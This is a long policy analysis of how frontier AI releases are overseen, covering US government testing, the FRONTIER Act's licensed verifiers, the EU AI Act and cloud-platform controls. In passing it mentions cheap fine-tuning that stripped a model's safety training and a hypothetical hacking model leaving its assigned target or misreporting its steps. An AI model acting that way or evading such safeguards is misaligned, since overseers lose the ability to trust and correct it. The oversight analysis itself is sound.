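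OpenAI presented its own case for the safety of GPT‑5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT‑5.6 models, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. It had not produced a complete working exploit by itself under the conditions OpenAI tested, and OpenAI judged it below the Critical threshold in its framework. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to defeat the safeguards. It wanted the preview to show whether those safeguards would also interfere with legitimate work.

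CAISI ran further tests before the public launch. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman later told CNBC that the company also had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

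The parties disagree about who decided on access. In a memo to staff obtained by The Information, Altman described government approval of individual customers. OpenAI's public post mentioned only telling officials which partners were participating. The company later said it had received a green light for the public launch. A White House official told Axios there had been no green light, because "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

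The official was probably right legally, since the order doesn't require anyone's permission. But OpenAI had just watched the government disrupt its main competitor's business, and it waited until officials were satisfied, explaining that cooperation was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. A request made under those conditions works much like an approval requirement, but without published criteria or an official who has to sign the decision.

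The release shows that government testing can be quick, because the public waited only 13 days after the partners got the model. There is also some sign the testing was useful. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Praise from a company that had objected to the process deserves some weight. But OpenAI needed good relations with the same officials for its next release, and such general praise doesn't show whether the changes removed a serious danger or improved safeguards that were already adequate.

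OpenAI's complaint that a permanent arrangement of this kind would delay access is not very persuasive, because the wait was only 13 days. Its complaint about officials picking customers is stronger, because CAISI could have run all its tests without any official seeing a list of OpenAI's partners. Government involvement in the list makes sense if the aim is to give hospitals and utilities early access, or to keep out a company with poor security. But it also gives officials influence over which businesses get a valuable tool before their competitors do, which fits poorly with the White House's claim that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

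### A framework that most developers have not seen

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish the document. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

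National security explains only some of this secrecy. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Hiding the tests makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, and hostile states could learn what worries the NSA. It is much harder to see why the procedure has to be secret, since a rival power gains little from knowing how a developer applies for review, how officials choose partners or whom a company can ask to reconsider a decision.

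Twenty-eight organisations sent Trump a letter on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions, but objected that a framework known only to the largest companies could shape the market in those companies' favour and help them capture their regulator. They also warned that it could hide a power to keep models from the public, and pointed out that Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject without seeing it. CBS News reported the next day that the White House had still not released the document.

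The framework could harm competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A large company can therefore schedule its launch around the review, have staff with security clearances ready and propose partners who suit it. A small company may not learn that its model is covered until it asks. It can ignore the framework, but Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

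This is a strong objection to how the administration has run its framework, but a much weaker one to government testing itself. Officials could meet most of it by publishing the procedure and general criteria while keeping the test questions and exact thresholds classified. They could also publish a short account of each review once the model is on sale. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points to a partial precedent in car safety, where the US highway safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need to pass the agency's tests before selling them, so the tests are useful largely because the results are published. CAISI, meanwhile, has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

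### Whether officials would use a veto fairly

A government that can stop dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed it. A president could delay a critic's product, or officials could approve a friendly company's model after a weak test. Supporters of government testing need an answer to this, because a more effective power is more tempting to misuse.

The events of June 2026 give some grounds to suspect unfair treatment but do not prove it. The government issued an order against Anthropic, which was in a legal and regulatory dispute with the administration at the time, and made a request to OpenAI. The two companies' models and safeguards also differed, which could justify different treatment. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and an honest official could not prove that the treatment was fair.

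In August, Democratic senators criticised the Trump administration's unpredictable treatment of new models and its opaque standards for judging national security risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), lawmakers asked for an unclassified explanation, within 30 days, of the standards that would justify restricting a model's development, release, export or customers. They argued that clear standards would still let the government act quickly when a risk was genuine.

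Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House". Senate Democrats also claimed that the confusion was driving American companies towards Chinese models. The effect of the confusion is difficult to separate from that of price, since the Chinese models are cheaper.

The testing body's independence has become less certain since then. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings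 to please the industry. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. One director lasted only days, the next resigned after a few months, and the agency has had no permanent leader since.

The administration's defenders have a reasonable reply. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some outsiders think CAISI might gain influence and funding by working closer to the president. Test results are of little use if nobody with authority reads them. But CAISI could influence decisions without giving the White House control over its findings. It could send its results to the White House and publish an unclassified version on the same day, which would let the president act on them and make them harder to alter.

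### Proposals to go further

Most proposals for a stronger government role would make testing more dependable but include less about who should approve a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to evaluate advanced models for dangerous capabilities, while existing agencies oversee AI in the uses they already regulate. This division is sensible because a national testing centre can find out whether a model writes working exploits, while a medical regulator is better placed to judge what happens when a hospital relies on the model. In its letters, the group is firmer about moving beyond developer-led oversight than about who would make the final decision on a model that tests badly.

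OpenAI has put forward a federal blueprint of its own. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises it, the plan would do three things:

- Congress would write state AI laws, including those of California and New York, into federal law and then bar the states from making their own.
- CAISI would become the government's main body for evaluating frontier models. It would also measure recursive self-improvement, meaning the extent to which AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones.
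- The whole government would work on resilience in computing, biological defence and cybersecurity, so that society could better withstand misuse.

The blueprint fits OpenAI's conduct over GPT-5.6. The company welcomes a capable government tester and has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, but it does not want officials to choose its customers. The blueprint would give developers a single set of rules and the public a better-equipped tester, but states could no longer go further if the federal rules proved weak. That would be a poor trade unless Congress also gave somebody the power to act on CAISI's findings.

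Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts who can carry out policy in the public's interest. Such experts would address the fear of political vetoes more directly than a new test would, but they could not protect a finding if their superiors may suppress it. They would need a right to publish or some protection against dismissal.

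Only Congress could make any of this binding on every developer. The Congressional Research Service describes the choice as keeping the voluntary approach or requiring tests of certain models before release. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require some models to be evaluated before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft covers security testing of frontier models. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's voluntary pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the government would need to act again because AI had advanced so quickly.

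A duty to submit models for testing is easier to justify than a general licence. It would end the unequal treatment of companies that volunteer and those that don't, and it would produce the evidence everyone else needs. It would not let an official block a product by doing nothing.

The harder case is a model that fails testing. Export controls are a poor tool for that because they concern foreign access, yet Anthropic responded to the June order by disabling its models for everyone. A narrower power would work better. Congress could let a named official pause a release for a limited time, on published grounds and with written reasons that a court could review. The government could then stop a dangerous model, and a political veto would be easier to expose.

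A law requiring every developer to hand over its models for testing would still depend on a competent tester. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and such a law would give it far more work than it has now.

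## The case for licensed private verifiers

CAISI's small budget is one reason to look outside government for people to check frontier models. Supporters of private verification want the state to set a standard and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet it. They expect that IVOs will grow as more models need checking, and that politicians will find it harder to interfere with a private body than with a government office.

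### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, work out the technical requirements and tests to achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

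Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators would compete mostly on cost and convenience, not on how safe their results are, because every regulator has to achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. One regulator might test a model's misuse filters with a team of human hackers and another with automated attacks. If both methods keep successful attacks below the same limit, the developer can choose the cheaper regulator. If one method doesn't, the government can suspend or revoke the licence of the regulator using it.

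Licensing private verifiers only works if the government can measure the outcome. It can count accidents that happen every week, but an AI catastrophe would be rare, and a careless verifier could have the same clean record as a careful one for years. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough technical expertise to judge the results, and that private regulators must believe they could really lose their licences. With private verification, the government would therefore need fewer experts, but some would still have to be very good.

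### Why private bodies might do it better

The newsletter Policy Gradients says that specialists in the AI industry have expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. A private verifier can pay salaries closer to those at the big developers than an agency can, and it can change its tests as soon as a new kind of attack appears, whereas an agency may need months of formal rulemaking. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model, argues that rules fixed in law will fall behind the technology and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

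Private verifiers' capacity should grow with demand because each new customer pays a fee, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to fund it. But fees alone do not supply experienced testers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which builds a formal model of a regulatory market, asks whether people will leave AI companies to found verifiers or whether existing institutions will take most of the work. Former developers would bring valuable knowledge, but they would also have friends at their former employers and might own shares in them. Private supply can also fall well behind demand, as medical device makers found when they had to wait for the EU's notified bodies, the private organisations that certify their products.

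The political argument for private verifiers became stronger in 2026. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) objects that the government's June action against Anthropic was not based on any systematic evaluation. He thinks private verifiers could protect such decisions from White House pressure. A president could not move a private verifier's staff into the White House, as the administration reportedly planned to do with CAISI officials, but could still press the officials who grant and revoke the verifier's licence. The protection would therefore be partial.

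### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs under that draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the full draft would have gone to as many as eight committees. The sponsors broke it up and introduced the main safety provisions separately.

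The new bill gives the licensing power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that it creates. An applicant has to describe its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. An IVO loses its licence if its independence is compromised, its methods become obsolete or models it verified turn out to be poorly protected. The last ground doesn't apply if the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception is a good rule because it gives the IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing.

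A developer would need an IVO only if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company with an equally dangerous model but lower revenue or AI spending would be exempt. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. An IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

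The developer chooses and hires its IVO. The bill does not state who pays, though Sexton assumes the developer does. The IVO examines the company's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including those for internal deployment. It can see unredacted records and speak to staff. At least every six months it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has less opportunity to soften the findings first. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether the response is enough.

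The IVO applies a surprisingly broad standard. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide what outcome the public should get, and private bodies to work out how to achieve it. Under the bill, the private body would also have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against a small chance of mass death. The Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for assessments, but would need to make them fairly specific to stop IVOs from making that judgement themselves.

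### From a 72-hour referral to an emergency order

If an IVO finds that Larch, the invented hacking model, lacks adequate safeguards and that a catastrophic attack could be imminent, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so the deadline doesn't limit the testing beforehand, which may take weeks.

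The Secretary can then choose to restrict Larch. Before issuing a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and a court can review it. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

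An order can cover particular users or means of access, so the Secretary could stop only the public release of Larch and let the forty trusted partners keep using it to repair their systems. Officials could not use other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Together these provisions come close to a limited, reviewable power to pause a release. But a Secretary could avoid them by giving a different reason for acting, and nothing obliges the Secretary to act on an IVO's warning about a politically favoured company.

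### The decision that the bill leaves out

Nobody outside the company would have to decide before launch whether the public should have the model. Sexton considers this a critical omission from both the FRONTIER Act and the earlier draft. The developer has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether to deploy a model, and a report on each new model by the day it launches. It doesn't need anyone's agreement. The eight duties in a staged release would fall as follows:

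| Duty | Who would have it under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Testing capabilities | Developer, with some third-party assessment |
| Testing safeguards | Developer and third party; the largest developers' IVOs assess whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Choosing early recipients | Nobody assigned |
| Vetting customers | Nobody assigned |
| Monitoring use | Developer; the IVO assesses its risk monitoring |
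| Reporting incidents | Developer, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| Approving wider access | Nobody outside the developer |
| Stopping or withdrawing | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |

A report every six months is a poor substitute for a stage gate. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2026, a developer could launch three models between reports. The bill partly addresses this. An IVO must send a further report within seven days of concluding that a model's new capabilities have overturned the IVO's earlier findings. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Either provision could lead to an assessment before an important release, but neither guarantees one.

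The bill is also weak on problems that are serious but not yet emergencies. Developers face fines for failing to answer an IVO's recommendations, but the bill sets no specific fine for answering and then leaving the fault in place. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such faults earlier. A simple amendment could require a written opinion from the IVO before each major release, with a published summary. The developer could still launch against the IVO's advice, but the public would be able to see that it had.

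Supervising all this would be a large job for a new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many tasks the Under Secretary would have, from writing the licensing rules to reviewing every developer's incident reports. The bill lets the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI whether Congress chooses government testing or IVOs, which suggests that private verification would do little to reduce what the government must spend on expertise.

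### State laws and the bill's prospects

The states have approached private verification differently, and none of the three main measures simply requires independent approval before each release. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Developers could have released models without certification, but they would have had a reason to seek it first, because it offered some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

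California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, and would let the public file complaints about them. The bill does not require developers to have an audit, so it sets no timing for one before or after release. But with such a register, other laws could require audits without each having to define a trustworthy auditor.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Under an annual schedule, an auditor might not examine a model launched in February until December. By then users would have revealed some faults that no laboratory test would find, and the auditor could also see whether the developer had kept its promises since the launch. But the audit would come too late to prevent any harm in the meantime.

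The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from enforcing their own requirements for frontier audits. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. This could leave a gap, because the federal duty to hire an IVO would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take a customer, and the licensing rules could take six months before that. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

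Trahan has since moved some way towards the states' position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of changes that would let more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her party will control the House from January. If Congress does not pass the bill before then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

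### What an audit can establish

The public doesn't learn much from a developer's truthful statement that an independent body has audited it, because the auditor may have spent a week reading documents the company selected or months testing its systems and questioning its engineers. External auditors under the White House accord could do either.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, and his co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification of the developer's claims, using methods that should still work if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The paper treats the lowest level as a reasonable starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels need techniques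 that auditors do not yet have.

White-box access can give a verifier some assurance, but it may not show whether the company is running the same model with the same safeguards for its customers. A verifier who can inspect logs and question staff may find a failure in monitoring without seeing the weights.

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs continuing access to records, people and systems, which is more than a time-limited audit provides. It would still fall short of the top of the scale, because an IVO gets information on request and can only request what it knows or suspects to exist. This limit matters even when a company is honest. An IVO that relied on OpenAI's incident log would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI itself did.

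### Verifiers who depend on their customers

A verifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Sexton warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps if Congress designs the system badly. A developer can switch to a verifier known for asking fewer difficult questions, without offering a bribe or even complaining, and the other verifiers will notice.

There is good experimental evidence that auditors misreport results when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that changing this arrangement helps. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly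 selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The problem could be worse in AI verification because only a handful of developers would be large enough to need an IVO, whereas Gujarat has a great many factories. A verifier with three customers could lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate are also harder to repeat than measurements of a chimney's emissions.

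Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it requires rules on conflicts of interest and that an IVO that loses its independence must lose its licence. The Under Secretary can also order a second assessment to check the first. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers had stayed independent. The post takes this as a sign that the drafters remembered what went wrong in finance.

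These protections are useful, but the developer can still choose its verifier. The bill is oddly stricter about the annual compliance audit, where neither party may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. For IVOs, it leaves such details to later rules. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Few companies would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them, but with this protection, losing its licence is nearly the only penalty a careless IVO faces.

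The Gujarat arrangement would be a better model. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could assign each developer an IVO for a fixed term and have a second IVO repeat part of its work. *Both eyes open* advises against rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to the current level of scrutiny and the regulators would have little reason to improve their tests. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found. Developers would lose their choice of verifier, and with it some of the price competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but that seems a small loss for companies that spend billions of dollars on each generation of models.

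### What private verifiers may not know

Private bodies cannot easily get the intelligence that government testers use, and the FRONTIER Act does not provide for showing an IVO the NSA's classified benchmark or the results. An IVO might therefore approve inadequate safeguards because it doesn't know which software flaws a hostile state is already exploiting.

Sexton expects access to classified information to be more cumbersome for IVOs. It would still be possible, because some of their staff could hold security clearances, as defence contractors' staff routinely do. But clearances take time and would exclude many foreign specialists from a field that already has too few specialists.

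An IVO can do most of its work without a security clearance. It can check whether a developer's monitoring covers every run, whether its filters stop disguised requests and whether its managers ignored a warning. In Larch's case, CAISI and the NSA could run the classified tests and tell the IVO how dangerous the model's hacking skills were, without revealing the questions. The IVO would then judge whether the developer's safeguards were strong enough for that level of danger. It would have to trust the government's rating, and the bill would need to require the government to provide one, because it currently requires the IVO to report to the government but not the reverse.

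## The case for giving deployers and cloud platforms duties of their own

An IVO could approve Larch's safeguards without knowing what a hospital plans to do with the model. The hospital might give Larch an administrator's password, connect it to the network that runs the wards and let it work overnight. No test at the developer's offices would show whether that was safe. Supporters of duties for deployers argue that many risks depend on the setting, so whoever controls the setting has to check it. They would also give duties to cloud platforms, because these companies know which customers are using a model and can cut them off.

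Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would assign each duty according to who controls that part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. For example, a developer controls the training and can foresee that some customers will try to write malware, while a hospital controls how its doctors use a diagnostic tool and can foresee that they may trust it too much. A bank that saves money by automating its credit scoring should, in his view, spend some of the saving on checks. He also warns that if only developers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly and justify it by saying that the provider had certified the system.

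Teichmann expects these four considerations to work together, but they can conflict. A small clinic controls how its staff use a model and benefits from it, but cannot find a fault hidden in the model's training. A legal duty to look for one would add paperwork but do very little for safety. The argument for deployer duties is strongest where the duties need local knowledge, such as deciding what the model may access, monitoring what it does and switching it off.

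The argument is stronger for AI agents. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the deployer sets an agent's goals, environment and limits. If two banks gave Larch the same task but only one let it connect to the open internet, that bank would be taking a much larger risk.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to divide these duties by law. It assigns them by role, and one company can have several roles at once.

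| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A company that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; further duties for the most capable models |
| Modifier | A company that trains someone else's model further | The duties of a model provider for its own changes, if they are large enough |
| System provider | A company that builds a hiring tool on the model | For high-risk uses: manage risks, document the system, have its conformity assessed, monitor it after sale |
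| Deployer | An employer that uses the hiring tool | For high-risk uses: follow the instructions, supervise, monitor, keep logs, report incidents |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, a model provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Companies that build the model into their own systems receive separate information about what it can and can't do.

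The most capable models come under Article 55 as well. The Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect it from theft, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Modifiers take on these duties only if their changes are large enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is a poor test of danger, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power than that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, and another that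 removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service.

A company can also become a system provider without building a system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, it becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer might turn a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants. The original provider must then help the new one, and since July 2026 this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is generous, since a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

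The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. The deployer can therefore halt its own stage of a release without anyone's approval.

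These duties apply only to a list of high-risk uses, and the EU has postponed them. The list covers a bank's use of AI to score loan applicants, but probably not its use of AI to search its own software for flaws. The forty partners who get Larch first would therefore have few duties under the Act, although at that stage nobody knows much about how the model behaves outside a laboratory.

### What the Code of Practice adds

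Providers of the most capable models can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Code, they must finish a full risk assessment before release and leave a safety margin for abilities that emerge later or that tests failed to bring out, and for ways round the safeguards. They must also send the AI Office a report on the model.

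Much of the Code concerns what happens after release. Providers commit to collecting users' feedback and giving enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, generally including versions with minimal safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. They must also repeat the risk assessment if the way the model is built into other systems changes substantially. Providers need information from deployers to meet this last commitment, because they may not know that a customer has connected a model to a power station unless the customer tells them.

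Information moves more slowly from developers to the companies that build on their models, which should receive a model's documentation within 14 days of asking. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so a partner that asked on the first day could have received the documents after the public got the model. Fourteen days may be enough for an ordinary product launch, but partners who are supposed to help check a model need the documents before they start.

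### What a cloud platform can do at each stage

The idea of using cloud companies as points of control began with training, when a developer rents thousands of processors for months. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, extends it to the everyday use of finished models. He builds on an argument by Heim and colleagues that companies selling computing power can secure models, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. For Larch, the platform could do the following:

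| Stage | Verify identity | Limit access by account | Keep logs | Revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Confirm which staff and programs are connecting | Restrict Larch to approved projects | Record every session, including those that other AI agents start | Shut down a session or the whole service |
| Government testers | Confirm the named testers | Offer them versions with fewer safeguards that nobody else can reach | Record who connected and when, but not the classified questions | End access when the review window closes |
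| Trusted partners | Confirm each organisation and the employees it nominates | Cap usage and switch off functions a partner doesn't need | Record requests and actions, with the contents encrypted | Suspend one partner or one employee |
| Public | Check anyone who wants advanced security functions | Set strict limits and relax them for verified customers | Look for patterns across accounts | Close accounts |

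Controlling access by account can make a restriction much narrower. Reliable records of who was behind each account might have let Anthropic obey the June order against foreign users without disabling its models for everyone. A cloud platform's logs could also serve as a second record of a developer's internal runs. Such a record might have exposed the attack on Hugging Face sooner if someone had been reading it.

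Identity checks become harder as access widens. A platform can investigate forty organisations properly, but the public stage brings huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, and an attacker can spread the work across several accounts. Keeping logs also creates a risk. A bank's requests to Larch would describe flaws that the bank hasn't repaired yet, so anyone who stole the logs could use them to rob it. The platform should encrypt the logs' contents and open them only for a specific reason.

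Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. He finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, though none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, giving the same rating for five and differing by one step on the other two. The general finding is still plausible, because cloud companies already verify customers, keep logs and close accounts for ordinary business reasons.

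The EU AI Act doesn't clearly define the role of cloud platforms that offer other companies' models. Meyers and colleagues counted more than 130 models on Google's platform and more than 1,700 on Microsoft's, but the Act seems to assume that a developer deals directly with each customer. It defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, whereas platforms mostly offer models. Treating a platform as the model's provider would also make little sense, because the platform can't document training it didn't do.

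It would be better to base the duties on what the platform does. A company that runs a model for its customers can check identities, keep logs and revoke access. A website that only stores files for download can do some identity checks but can do very little to revoke access. The law would also need to restrict what platforms do with the records, because several sell their own models alongside competitors' models and would otherwise learn a great deal about those competitors' customers.

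### A bank with early access to Larch

A bank among Larch's forty trusted partners might want to find flaws in its payment system before criminals do. It should first test Larch on a copy of the system that contains no real customer data. Its engineers could plant known flaws to see how many Larch finds, count the false alarms, and check whether the repairs it suggests break anything else. They should also check whether Larch stays inside the system it was assigned, which passwords it can reach, and whether the engineers can stop it halfway through a task.

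Once Larch works on live systems, the bank has to take precautions that the developer can't take from outside. It has to watch Larch's commands and external connections, and give a named person on each shift the authority to switch it off. It should limit access to the few employees who need it, since one dishonest engineer could steal a working exploit. It also has to check that engineers still review Larch's repairs after the first hundred have turned out fine.

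A bank that uses AI for a high-risk purpose such as credit scoring can meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law. This avoids two sets of controls for one activity. The arrangement will work only if banking supervisors examine how the model behaves as well as who in the bank approved it.

There is a good deal that the bank needs from the developer:

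- the results of tests of Larch's hacking ability and safeguards, in enough detail to decide what Larch may touch
- known failures, such as leaving its assigned target or misreporting which steps it has taken
- notice before the developer changes the model or its safeguards, because the bank's own tests apply only to the version it tested
- prompt warning of serious incidents at other partners
- the logs of its own use, if the developer or the cloud platform holds them
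- a contact who can answer at night and has the power to act.

Whatever the developer sends, the bank can't establish whether training left a fault that its tests didn't trigger, whether the developer's servers are secure, or whether the version it receives is the one CAISI examined. It also can't judge how dangerous Larch would be if malicious people used it, because its staff use the model for defence and see only their own systems. If the bank reports three uneventful months, that is useful evidence about Larch in a well-run bank, but only weak evidence about Larch on the open market.

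### Early users as verifiers

Together, forty such organisations would still learn a lot, but most of what they learn now stays in-house. The forum post *Proposal* suggests making them publish it. It calls its plan the "Glasswing Standard", after Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos. The big developers and the government would agree on a standing group of early users for new models. During two or three months of exclusive access, each member would regularly report whether it thought the model was safe yet.

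At first the reports would be advisory. Each organisation could decide what to examine and what "safe" meant, and it would have no authority over the release and no liability for being wrong. Over several releases, the public would see whose judgement had been good. Later, governments might build a formal approval process, perhaps one requiring a large majority of the early users to agree. The author wants to begin with transparency because developers have little reason to oppose it. The scheme is described as a defence against ordinary misuse, not against superintelligent AI.

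The early users would have mixed incentives. A bank or a maintainer of widely used software has good reason to examine the model carefully and report frankly, because it has much to lose if criminals get the model before it has repaired its systems. But an organisation that wants early access to the next model has a reason to please the developer, and one that has a tool its competitors lack has a reason to recommend delaying wider release. In the comments, a critic objects that a few months is a significant part of a model's life. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 in less than two months, so the advantage could last for an entire model generation.

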